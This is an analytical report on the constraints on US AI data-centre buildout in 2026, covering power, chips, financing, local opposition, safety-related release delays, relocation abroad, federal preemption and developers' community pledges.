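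Lenders also need AI to earn money, which depends on how quickly other businesses adopt it. Adoption of a new technology can take decades. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about another 20 years to reach half. Owners had to redesign their factories around the motors to get the full benefit, and many waited until their old equipment wore out.

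AI is spreading much faster than that, but perhaps not fast enough for its investors. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports that the leading laboratories added less new recurring revenue in the third quarter than SemiAnalysis had expected. Yet customers take nearly all the computing power that companies build, and CoreWeave's revenue rose 168% in a year. Slow adoption therefore limits AI's effect on the economy now, but it would limit the construction of computing capacity mainly by making investors less willing to fund it.

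### How long it takes to build

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in computing power would soon slow because each new expansion takes longer than the last. Its estimates were:

| What a laboratory needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
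| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors are unlikely to spend a trillion dollars at once on something that may not pay. They prefer to expand in steps and see what each step earns before paying for the next, so growth slows as the steps take longer.

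Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power at the time, and the total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

Spending has not slowed yet. TrendForce expected it to more than double in 2026, but Bloomberg Intelligence expects growth in cloud companies' investment to fall from about 40% in 2027 to less than 10% in 2028 (何, 2026, *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩*). That fits Epoch AI's argument, though high interest rates or political opposition could produce the same result.

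Epoch AI estimates that a one-year moratorium delays a project about as much as making it ten times larger would. The delay can be shorter in practice, because a developer can apply for permits while it raises money or waits for an electrical transformer. Hearings slow a project only when they last longer than everything else it is waiting for.

Fewer data centres would slow some parts of AI more than others. Epoch AI thought laboratories could keep increasing the computing power in their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of what they had. That would leave less for experiments or customers.

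### Why so many 2026 projects are late

In March 2026, Sightline Climate (2026) estimated that 30–50% of the data centre capacity due that year would not open by December. It was tracking 777 large projects announced since 2024, with a combined demand of 190 gigawatts. About 16 gigawatts of this was due in 2026, so the estimate implies 5–8 gigawatts would be late.

Sightline attributed the delay to power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition but did not say how much each contributed. Olivia Wang, one of its analysts, told Latitude Media that community resistance was "now a true material driver of attrition", meaning that it was making developers drop projects. Yet Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations at that point, just over 1% of the projects it tracked. For a quarter of the projects due in 2026, developers had not said where the electricity would come from.

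The previous year's delays also suggest that opposition caused less than half of the problem. Of the 110 projects due in 2025, 26% were late, and developers had planned most of those before the backlash grew. If about a quarter of projects run late anyway, opposition can explain only part of the rise from there to between 30% and 50%, because equipment and labour shortages also worsened.

Patrizio's article describes a July report by the energy intelligence firm Currence that repeats the 30–50% range. The report also has the same 777 projects and 190 gigawatts, so it shouldn't count as a second estimate.

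Knuhtsen and colleagues think the whole estimate is too high because many of the projects were never likely to open in 2026. Their forecast of the data centres that the largest companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of the year changed by only about 1% in six months. Satellite images showed that just two of those companies were building more than the 5 gigawatts Sightline had counted for the country. SemiAnalysis sells data that competes with Sightline's, but the images are hard to dismiss if it read them correctly.

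The article also describes delays that had little to do with local opposition. A developer in New Jersey promised the first 50-megawatt building of a data centre in four months, but late deliveries and slow installation of the cooling equipment stretched this to 10 or 11 months. Moratoriums were mostly in places where they stopped very little. Four Indiana counties that adopted one had no data centres, and developers had planned less than 5 megawatts in Maine when its legislature voted for a statewide pause.

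In New Mexico, power and consent were much harder to separate. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure planned a huge campus in Doña Ana County that would generate its own electricity from gas. They applied for permits for two plants, each just below the pollution level that triggers stricter permit rules. State officials found that both could exceed that level, received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and postponed their decision from April to July 2026.

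Oracle then switched to fuel cells, which pollute much less but still need gas. The State Land Office had already refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators began a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved the date for the site's first power from 2027 to 2029.

This would probably count as a power delay in a list of causes. But the project had no gas partly because a public landowner said no, and opponents had slowed each application. The pollution limits would have applied even if nobody had protested. Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude that opposition rarely kills a well-funded project of this size but can add enough months to make it miss its contract deadlines.

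### Delays for safety

Safety concerns held up several AI models in 2026, usually for much less time than a data centre dispute lasts. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI never released that model, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited about a month longer for a new model.

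In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was worried about the model's hacking ability. About two months later, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The US Commerce Department also temporarily restricted the Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic released new versions of both in November, so the restriction could have delayed Fable's next version by five months at most.

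The White House accord that leading AI companies signed on 29 September does not seem to have delayed any releases so far. It is voluntary, and its first deadline, for forming internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors, is 31 December. OpenAI and Anthropic both released major models after signing it and before that deadline.

Safety delays add up if they happen with every model, and OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. These delays also affect models directly, while a blocked data centre affects them only by limiting the supply of computing power. But a laboratory can keep training the next model while it fixes or abandons the last one. So far, safety requirements have delayed public access by weeks or months and have probably delayed development by less.

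### The market fall of 5 November 2026

Two days after the US congressional elections, the S&P 500, an index of large companies, fell 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.5%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026). An index of semiconductor companies fell 11.5%. Much of the coverage attributed the falls to fears that newly elected Democrats would restrict data centres. CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) made that connection the same afternoon.

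If investors did sell for that reason, the fall gives some indication of the shadow price of consent, because it reflects how much profit they expected companies to lose if permission became scarcer. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a pause on approvals until legislators adopted protections, and Ohio's, Amy Acton, had backed a conditional moratorium. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, quotes the analyst Dan Ives, who expected at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States to disappear and thought up to 20% could face a much longer approval process.

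The timing fits this explanation poorly. Investors knew the main election results on 4 November, and the S&P 500 rose 1.6% that day. The Dow Jones index had its best day after a midterm election in 44 years (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). No new restriction took effect on 5 November.

But shares in two companies that depend heavily on new data centres had already fallen during the rally. The electricity producer Vistra lost 14%, and Vertiv lost 13%. Shares in some of the largest technology companies, which pay for data centres, rose. These moves are better evidence about consent than the next day's fall, because a general loss of confidence would not explain why Vistra and Vertiv fell while the market was rising.

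Investors had other reasons to sell on the 5th. South Korea's main share index had fallen 5.3% overnight and Taiwan's 3.2%. During the day, the chip companies Qualcomm and Arm fell about 11% each after weak earnings reports, and oil prices rose again after dropping the day before. Investors had also been worrying for weeks about whether AI would earn enough. CoreWeave lost almost a quarter of its value in one week of October, before the election.

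The fall in chip shares is particularly hard to explain by a shortage of permission alone. If chips are the scarcest input, a chipmaker that loses an order from Texas can sell those chips to someone else. Either investors expected chips to become plentiful, or they also had other reasons to sell.

Share prices also reflect both how likely an event is and how much damage it would do. Suppose a company would lose 30% of its value if Texas and several other states stopped construction. If investors raise the chance of that from 10% to 40%, its shares should fall by about 9%. They could fall by the same amount if investors became certain of a much milder restriction, so we can't infer how tight the limit would be from the size of a fall. A limit that doesn't bind today can also move prices if investors expect it to bind later.

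Prices recovered most of the loss within a week.

| Market close | S&P 500 | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November | 7,689 | 25,737 |
| 5 November | 7,354 | 24,315 |
| 6 November | 7,377 | 24,579 |
| 11 November | 7,619 | 25,466 |

AI stocks partly rebounded on the 6th (Mollman, *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*, 2026). On the 11th, CoreWeave rose 25% after reporting strong revenue and raising its forecast, and other AI shares followed (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks rebound as CoreWeave reignites AI rally*, 2026). By then the S&P 500 had regained about four-fifths of its one-day loss and stood above its Election Day close. It was within 2.6% of its record (Associated Press, *AI stocks lead Wall Street rebound*, 2026).

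Good news about customers evidently did a lot to calm investors, even though neither governor-elect had taken office and a pause was still possible. The recovery also came despite fears of higher interest rates, after the ten-year government bond yield had passed 5%.

Spending forecasts did not recover with share prices. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that SemiAnalysis had cut its forecast of world spending on AI chips by 28% for 2028 and 40% for 2030. SemiAnalysis attributed the cuts mainly to tighter financing and the laboratories' slower revenue growth, and less to delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American capacity. New regulatory obstacles reduced the capacity it expected to open in 2028.

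何 reports that in December Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neocloud investment up to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion. Bloomberg blamed problems with construction, permits and financing, along with high bond yields. It also lowered its forecast for data centre spending by 11% for Microsoft and 2% for Amazon, partly because politicians had turned towards stricter controls after the election.

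These are analysts' forecasts, and actual spending may differ. Political opposition should affect Microsoft's sites and a neocloud's in much the same way, but expensive loans hurt the neocloud far more. The much deeper cut for neoclouds therefore suggests that money was a larger concern than political opposition.

### Has American construction fallen?

There is no good evidence yet that the United States is adding less data centre capacity than before. Sightline counted nearly 6 gigawatts of large data centres opening worldwide in 2025, a record, and told Axios that 2026 was on course to beat it. In October, SemiAnalysis found that the biggest American technology companies were starting more construction than ever.

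Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* reports that capacity under construction fell 5.7% in a year nationwide and 29% in Northern Virginia. It attributes the Virginia decline to a lack of grid capacity and land. The property firm CBRE found record construction in the first half of 2026, but Introl's figures probably describe an earlier period.

Capacity opening now is a poor measure of the recent backlash's effect. In October, most of the largest sites due in 2027 were already more than half finished. Most projects that officials refused in the autumn of 2026 would have opened in 2028 or later. Similarly, nuclear output in the United States kept rising for years after utilities stopped ordering reactors.

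Public opposition may have its first visible effect soon. The 5.8 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis now expects to be late were due between mid-2027 and mid-2028. That is about 12% of the 50 gigawatts it forecast worldwide for 2027, although it did not attribute all of the delay to opposition.

### How consent compares with the other limits

On nearly every test, the evidence that power limits the pace of AI is stronger than the evidence that consent does. Developers pay in advance for generators and plan their own power stations, and those who found electricity early are building fastest. The evidence for consent includes the fall in Vistra's and Vertiv's value when investors expected pauses, and a statement by Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, that every large cloud company was now considering whether to build abroad. But companies can consider building abroad without committing to it,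 and no large state has yet lifted a pause, so nobody has seen whether construction would jump after one was lifted.

The US also has many more proposed sites than it can use. The investment research firm Bernstein estimated in October that only about 35% of the planned pipeline was credible, as Parekh reports. Many of the rest lack power or money, so opposition reduces the amount built nationally only when it blocks sites that have both.

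| Limit | United States to the end of 2027 | United States, 2028–2030 | China now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and equipment | Probably the tightest limit on most large sites | Still tight, but easing as factories expand | Not binding |
| Chips and memory | Could overtake power in 2027 | Eases if new chip factories open on time | Binding |
| Money | Binding for neoclouds, much less so for the largest companies | Could become the main limit if AI revenue disappoints | Less of a problem than chips |
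| Local consent | Binding in some counties | Could bind nationally if Texas and other large states pause together | No sign that it binds |
| Safety rules | Delay releases by weeks or months | Depends on laws that legislators have not yet passed | Foreign export controls matter more |
| Adoption by firms | Limits AI's economic effects more than construction | Affects construction through investors | Probably similar |

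The entries for 2028–2030 are much less certain than the others. Texas affects them most because so many projects there are seeking power. Moving these projects elsewhere would be harder if other states with available electricity were also refusing data centres. A shortage of customers or loans would make it easier for companies to avoid hostile places, because they would need fewer sites.

Texas could also provide the best test of whether consent is the tighter limit. If Hinojosa pauses approvals after taking office, data centre construction starts there should fall within months. If starts in other states rise by about as much, the pause will have moved construction elsewhere without reducing the national total. If they don't, and power equipment and chips become easier to buy over the same period, consent will have become the tighter limit.

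## Can companies and governments build AI without local consent?

A company that loses a zoning vote can build somewhere else, generate its own power, or ask a higher level of government to overrule the refusal. So far, moving has worked much better than turning to the federal government. President Trump's plan to override state AI laws would leave most rules on data centres in place, and an appeals board has halted the first data centre that federal officials approved on public land.

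### What it costs to wait or move

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In the United States, the centre would be worth about $10 billion over its life. The paper also estimates how much of that value the owner would lose if something went wrong.

| Setback for a 100-megawatt American site | Value lost |
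|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $550 million |
| Electricity costing twice as much | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to buyers | $172 million |

These figures give a rough estimate of what seeking local consent costs a developer. If hearings were the only thing holding up the site, its owner should be willing to pay up to $550 million to avoid a year of them. Moving to a state without tax incentives would be worthwhile only if it saved more than about seven months. But $550 million is 5.5% of the site's value, so a developer should prefer waiting a year to switching to a site worth 10% less.

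Developers often need to move only a short distance to avoid local opposition. The AI Now Institute describes a project that met opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved across the state line to Mississippi. The developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, kept its existing data centres in Memphis, so the move was more an expansion than a departure. The institute objects that the project still affects the same people, who breathe the same air and drink the same water.

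Trump has encouraged states to compete for rejected projects. After New York's pause in July, he wrote that Alabama, Florida, Texas, Arizona and many other states wanted the companies (Griffing 2026, *Trump Pushes Hard For Data Centers*). Texas has since elected a governor who campaigned for a pause there.

### Where the capacity went from Singapore and Ireland

Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because it was short of energy and land. The Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait, then attracted $35 billion of investment, according to Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026). Malaysia overtook Singapore as the region's fastest-growing location for data centres.

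Some of Johor's boom was probably displaced from Singapore, but Johor also had cheaper land, and its boom continued after Singapore's pause ended. But Singapore allowed little new capacity after the pause, selecting projects totalling about 80 megawatts in 2023, so it is hard to tell how much Johor would have built anyway.

Johor now faces some of the same objections. Protests there this year over a data centre complex were the first of their kind in Malaysia (AsiaOne, 2026, *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out*). The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects data centres to account for about 40% of Johor's electricity demand by 2035 (Hsiao, 2026, *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*). In October a Malaysian minister complained that officials sometimes approve projects without checking the water supply (Alhadjri, 2026,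 *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*).

Johor has responded by rationing water to data centres. Its 19 operating data centres asked for 73.1 million litres a day and received approval for 21.3 million, or 29% (EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026)). Officials are limiting the industry even though the approved amount is only about 1% of the state's treated water and they blame drought for falling reservoirs.

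Ireland is a less clear case of displacement. In 2022 its grid operator, EirGrid, indicated that it did not expect to connect new data centres around Dublin until 2028. Data centres' share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, because sites that already had connection agreements kept expanding. The limit mainly affected later projects, and there is no good count of how many of those went to other countries. In December 2025 Ireland's energy regulator allowed new connections again, provided that data centres supply generation or storage to match their demand.

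The two governments' experience suggests that a pause can send new projects abroad while existing data centres continue to grow. Neither government was mainly responding to public refusal, but a developer has the same reasons to leave whether officials or neighbours closed the site.

### The Gulf states and American chips

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major data centre takes about 22 months from approval to operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. In their model, a one-year delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The estimates leave out permits and planning before construction, which is when most American opponents act, so parts of the United States with long hearings may already be less attractive than the country's ranking suggests.

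The Gulf states want to host data centres. *Pausing isn't policy*, an essay in Asterisk by the policy advocate Nat Purser, cites a projection that data centre capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. That increase of 2.3 gigawatts is small compared with the 50 gigawatts the world may add in 2027 alone.

Building there has become riskier since the war with Iran began in February 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that insuring $100 million of property against war now costs $5 million, 19 times as much as before the war. In their model, a war that delayed construction by a year and raised other costs would leave a site in the UAE worth 7.8% less than an American one.

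Companies also need American permission to send advanced chips to the Gulf. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, had about 100,000 similar chips and more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity, so 35,000 chips would fill a site of roughly 70 megawatts. American cloud companies can get separate licences, but a developer that builds in the Gulf to avoid a county board still needs federal approval.

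Congress could make moving data centres abroad much harder. Senator Bernie Sanders's moratorium bill would restrict exports of computing equipment to countries without comparable AI rules. Purser objects that this restriction would impose American domestic priorities on other countries, and that a pause without it would send data centres to places with weaker environmental standards.

### Avoiding the public grid

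A data centre with its own gas turbines or fuel cells can open without waiting for a grid connection. Its developer can also answer the complaint that households will pay for new power lines. Based on the figures in the table, paying twice as much for electricity would be worthwhile if it let a site open about ten months sooner.

It isn't clear that companies are saving that much time. Helen Kou of the research firm BloombergNEF told Latitude Media in early 2026 that the average time to develop a data centre had not fallen, despite new ways of supplying power. Developers told her firm that local permits and grid connections were the main obstacles. But few sites with their own power had opened by then, so the average is weak evidence of how much time on-site power can save.

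When data centres generate their own power, residents object to pollution instead of worrying about electricity bills. xAI installed gas turbines in Memphis in 2024 and ran them before it had an air permit. Residents and civil rights groups protested, and in July 2025 the county health department permitted 15 turbines. Oracle's New Mexico project depended on a disputed gas pipeline even with cleaner fuel cells. Ireland's government said in 2022 that off-grid data centres powered mainly by on-site fossil fuels would not fit national policy.

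Latitude Media reports that combining a data centre with its own power station works best in Texas, while utility rules complicate it in most other states. Republican Senator Tom Cotton has proposed loosening federal energy rules for data centres that supply their own electricity, but those data centres would still need land and local permits.

### Data centres in orbit

A data centre in orbit would have no neighbours to object to it, and in a suitable orbit its solar panels would receive almost constant sunlight. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip that data centres use for AI. Google announced that month that it planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. Orbital computing is still being tested and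 is far from replacing a hyperscale data centre.

Heat is one of the main difficulties. There is no air or water in orbit to carry it away, so a satellite has to radiate it into space. An ideal surface at absolute temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, that is 459 watts, or 918 from a panel that radiates from both sides:

area for 100 megawatts = 100,000,000 ÷ 918 ≈ 109,000 square metres

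That is about 15 football pitches, without accounting for heat from the Sun and the Earth. Hotter radiators could be smaller, but the chips would have to tolerate the heat. Google's researchers estimated that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 a kilogram, perhaps by the mid-2030s, for the cost of launching such a system to be comparable to the energy costs of a data centre on the ground.

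Putting data centres in orbit would not end the need for permission either. Satellite operators need radio and launch licences, astronomers already object to large numbers of satellites, and people live near launch sites.

### Building on federal land

The federal government owns large areas of the American West, and a city's zoning rules may not apply on that land. In July 2025 Trump ordered officials to find public land for data centres. The first test of this approach came near Boulder City, Nevada, where the developer Townsite Solar 2 had failed to get the city's approval to build a data centre on city land. It then turned to a federal site about three miles outside the city, where it already had permission for a solar farm.

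In the summer of 2026, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages the site, let the developer replace the solar farm with an 80-acre data centre. According to *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* (Groetzinger, 2026), the agency held no public comment period and prepared no new environmental review. The BLM reasoned that the two projects would have similar effects.

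Boulder City's council voted unanimously to appeal, and the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, also appealed. An appeals board within the Interior Department then suspended the approval (Solis, 2026, *Judge halts data center construction on public land*). It found that the BLM had probably broken environmental law by treating a data centre as "substantially the same" as a solar farm. Weeks later the BLM asked for the approval to be set aside so it could reconsider. The project was still in dispute in early December, according to KSBY's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026).

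The attempt to save time has therefore delayed the developer by at least three months. A proper review might have prevented this mistake, but Groetzinger, who works for a conservation group, sees a more basic legal problem. The 1976 law on federal land lists the uses for which the BLM can grant a right-of-way, such as pipelines and roads, and data centres are not among them. The BLM would probably have to rely on a clause for other facilities "in the public interest", and no court has applied that clause to a data centre.

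The BLM had at least 16 more applications by October and was reportedly considering a 3,700-acre campus near Twin Falls, Idaho. Federal land could still become an important alternative, especially in Nevada, where the federal government manages about 80% of the land. But a site on federal land needs power, water and roads, some of which may have to come from the communities that refused the project.

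### Overriding state and local rules

In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December that year, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, put some federal grants at risk for states with laws the administration considered burdensome, and directed officials to draft a federal law that would preempt, or override, such laws.

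The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also told those officials not to propose preempting state laws on data centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. This limit applies to the draft law, but it doesn't expressly protect data centre laws from the task force or the threat to grants. That may be why Center for American Progress' *President Trump’s AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* argues that the order breaks the administration's promise to exempt such laws.

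An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and the administration's legal theories might face significant obstacles in court, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft covered laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), so it would not obviously affect zoning. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reports that by late September the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

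State governments could overrule towns more easily, and many have done so to allow more housing. But Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that this is unlikely to work for data centres, because governors are restricting them too. Texas may be a test case, because a state senator has promised to challenge San Marcos's ban on data centres, the first by a city in the state (Hallas, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*, 2026). Texas legislators overrode Denton's fracking ban within months, but the governor-elect would now have to sign a similar law for data centres or let it become law unsigned.

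Trump continues to support data centre construction. In August he wrote that communities without them would "end up being backwards and poor", and in November he was still insisting that companies build them in America (Goldwasser (2026), *San Diego cities push back on data centers*). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January (Smith (2026), *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Members of the new Congress want stricter AI rules, but these would have to survive Trump's veto (Londono (2026), *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). The federal government will probably neither impose a national pause nor stop local ones.

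Supporters of overriding local opposition also appeal to national security. Trump wrote that China "could not be happier" about the movement against data centres, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries hosting AI's infrastructure will shape how people use it. National security is a reason to keep data centres in the United States or allied countries, but a much weaker reason to overrule any particular county, since a site in another state would serve the same purpose.

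### Why land is harder to override than software

Congress can override a state's chatbot rules by passing a law that forbids the state to enforce them. A company can then sell its chatbot there without further help from the state. The argument for a single national rule is also strong, because the same software is used in every state.

A data centre needs officials to do things such as approve a substation, supply water and widen a road. In a 1992 case about radioactive waste, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot order states to carry out a federal programme. Congress could still overrule zoning directly, take land or attach conditions to grants, but opponents could challenge each of these steps in court.

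The 1996 Telecommunications Act, which Reason cites, is a partial precedent. It stops local governments from banning mobile phone service altogether or rejecting a mast that meets federal emissions limits because of its radio emissions. But local governments kept most of their power over where masts go. A mast is also much smaller than a data centre, and the people living near it get a better phone signal.

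Overriding local control of land is also politically harder for legislators than preempting rules on software. Preempting a software rule angers people across the country a little, but forcing a data centre on a town angers voters who know where it is and whom to blame.

### Yucca Mountain

Fritz Scharpf's idea of input legitimacy suggests that overriding local opposition could make it worse. If residents object partly because they had no say, removing their remaining say gives them another reason to object. It may also win them allies who don't mind data centres but care about local control. Campaigners made a similar prediction about the December 2025 order. One said in Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025) that the order put the administration at odds with more than two-thirds of Americans, though she already opposed the industry.

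The federal plan to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain, Nevada, is a useful historical test of building without local consent. A 1982 law required the Department of Energy to compare several sites and plan for two repositories, with the second expected to be in the east. In 1987 Congress passed what Nevadans called the "Screw Nevada bill", which dropped the comparison and directed the department to study only Yucca Mountain.

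Nevada's governor vetoed the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site in 2002, and Congress overrode the veto, as a 1982 law allowed. The state kept fighting the site by filing lawsuits and refusing water permits. In 2007 Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who had opposed the project for years, became Senate majority leader. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the licence application in 2010, and funding soon stopped. The government had spent about $15 billion, and the site has never received any waste.

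Nevada might have fought the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository under any procedure, since people dread nuclear waste and the state has no nuclear power plants. But there is some evidence from New Mexico that procedure mattered. A repository for military nuclear waste opened there in 1999 near the town of Carlsbad, whose leaders had invited it, after the state gained some power to regulate it. Other differences between the two sites may explain the outcomes, however. In Nevada, the most effective opposition came from the state, while officials in Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, often supported the project.

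Opponents of Yucca Mountain also had more than 20 years to gain power in Washington. A company can build a data centre in about two years, so it could finish before a hostile government took office.

### Do people accept finished projects?

Supporters of building without local consent can reply that people often accept a project once it exists. In Stockholm, most residents opposed a charge for driving into the city before a trial began in January 2006. Traffic fell, and a narrow majority voted that September to keep the charge. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory surveyed Americans living within five miles of a wind turbine and found that about 8% had a negative view of it.

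Fears about data centres that turn out to be exaggerated should fade in the same way. If bills don't rise and the fans are quiet, many neighbours may stop thinking about the building. But the wind survey may overstate how many people changed their minds, because some who disliked the turbines could have moved away, and newcomers knew about the turbines when they moved in. Stockholm's residents also knew they would get to vote after the trial, whereas a town cannot easily remove a finished data centre.

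Northern Virginia is the hardest case for the argument that residents get used to data centres. It has had them for decades, yet Virginia accounted for nine of the 16 disputes in Data Center Watch's first report. Residents may well have accepted the older buildings while objecting to the number still to come. A government that forces through one project could therefore find that residents get used to it but still fight the next one.

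## What can AI developers do to win consent?

AI developers have mostly tried to win consent with money. They have promised to cover their electricity costs, pay local taxes in full and help retrain workers, and some of their founders and investors have spent heavily on elections. Studies of nuclear waste sites and wind farms suggest that payment alone often fails, and that residents are more willing to accept a project when they could have refused it. None of the developers' main pledges gives residents the power to refuse a project.

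### Promises about bills, water and jobs

Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), published on 13 January, makes five commitments to places where the company builds, owns and operates data centres. Microsoft will ask for electricity rates high enough to protect other customers, return more water than it uses, train local workers, pay local property taxes without seeking a reduction, and fund AI training and charities.

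Some of these commitments are narrower than they sound. Microsoft aims to cut its "water-use intensity", the water used relative to a data centre's activity, by 40% by 2030. If activity tripled, total water use would still rise by 80%. The tax promise covers local property taxes but not state incentives, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues valued at $338 million for a 100-megawatt site.

Microsoft's main example is Quincy, Washington, where it has built more than 20 data centres since 2008. The town's poverty rate fell from 29.4% in 2013 to 13.1% in 2023. Poverty also fell nationally over that decade, though by much less, and Microsoft chose a town where things had gone well.

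OpenAI followed a week later with *Stargate Community* (2026), which promises a separate plan for each site in Stargate, its American data centre programme, and says the company will pay its own way on energy. In Wisconsin, OpenAI's partners will fund all the power infrastructure through a special electricity rate and spend at least $175 million on local infrastructure and water restoration. Voters in Port Washington, which hosts one of the Wisconsin campuses, still chose by two to one to have a say over future tax districts.

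OpenAI calls Stargate "a partnership with communities", but the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone land for the project in 2025. The developer, one of OpenAI's partners, sued, and the township settled.

On 11 February, Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need, and to cover the rise in power prices that its demand causes until new power plants can meet that demand. The second promise is harder to keep. If a one-gigawatt data centre raised the wholesale price by $1 per megawatt-hour in a region where other customers use 100 million megawatt-hours a year, those customers would pay up to $100 million more a year, although the data centre would use less than 9 million megawatt-hours. The increase doesn't appear as a separate item on anyone's bill, so somebody has to estimate what the price would otherwise have been. Anthropic plans to do this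 with utilities and outside experts. For computing power it leases in existing data centres, it says only that it is "exploring further ways" to address the effect on prices.

Seven companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge on 4 March. The American Public Power Association lists them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. They agreed to supply or buy the power they need, pay for all grid upgrades, and pay for the capacity built for them even if they don't use it. That would change who pays in many places. According to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, ordinary customers in seven eastern and midwestern states are covering $4.4 billion of transmission upgrades for data centres. Merino (2026) reports in *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge* that nearly 200 more companies and other organisations joined the pledge in July.

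The largest promise to workers is RAISE US, a nonprofit that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb launched on 25 June. Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) says the group had secured more than half of its $1 billion target. Its main technology partners are Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, and its other partners include many companies and philanthropies. Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah will test its ideas, which include wage insurance and incentives for companies to retrain workers instead of laying them off.

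The fund is small compared with the job losses that some of its supporters expect. Boak's *One of the Democratic Party's brightest stars is co-founding a group* (2026) reports that Boston Consulting Group, which backs RAISE US, estimated that AI could eliminate as many as 25 million American jobs in five years. The fund's $500 million comes to $20 for each of those jobs. RAISE US hopes that states will copy whatever works, so the results of its pilots matter more than its budget. But the record of earlier programmes is discouraging. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) cites a study of 23 million people in federal workforce programmes, which found that retraining rarely moved them into jobs less exposed to automation.

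### Which promises are enforceable

The White House pledge is voluntary, so a company that breaks it mainly risks its reputation and political goodwill, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's analysis, *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*. The pledge also doesn't define what counts as new power, so a company might claim credit for a plant already under construction. When Duke Energy joined in July, North Carolina's governor and attorney general asked the utility to turn its promise into enforceable protections for customers, according to McLaughlin's *NC leaders push Duke Energy* (2026).

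A company's promise about electricity becomes binding when a state commission writes it into an approved rate. The company then has to pay even if its managers change their minds. Microsoft supports such a rate for "Very Large Customers" in Wisconsin. Towns can also write promises about noise, water or jobs into a permit or contract.

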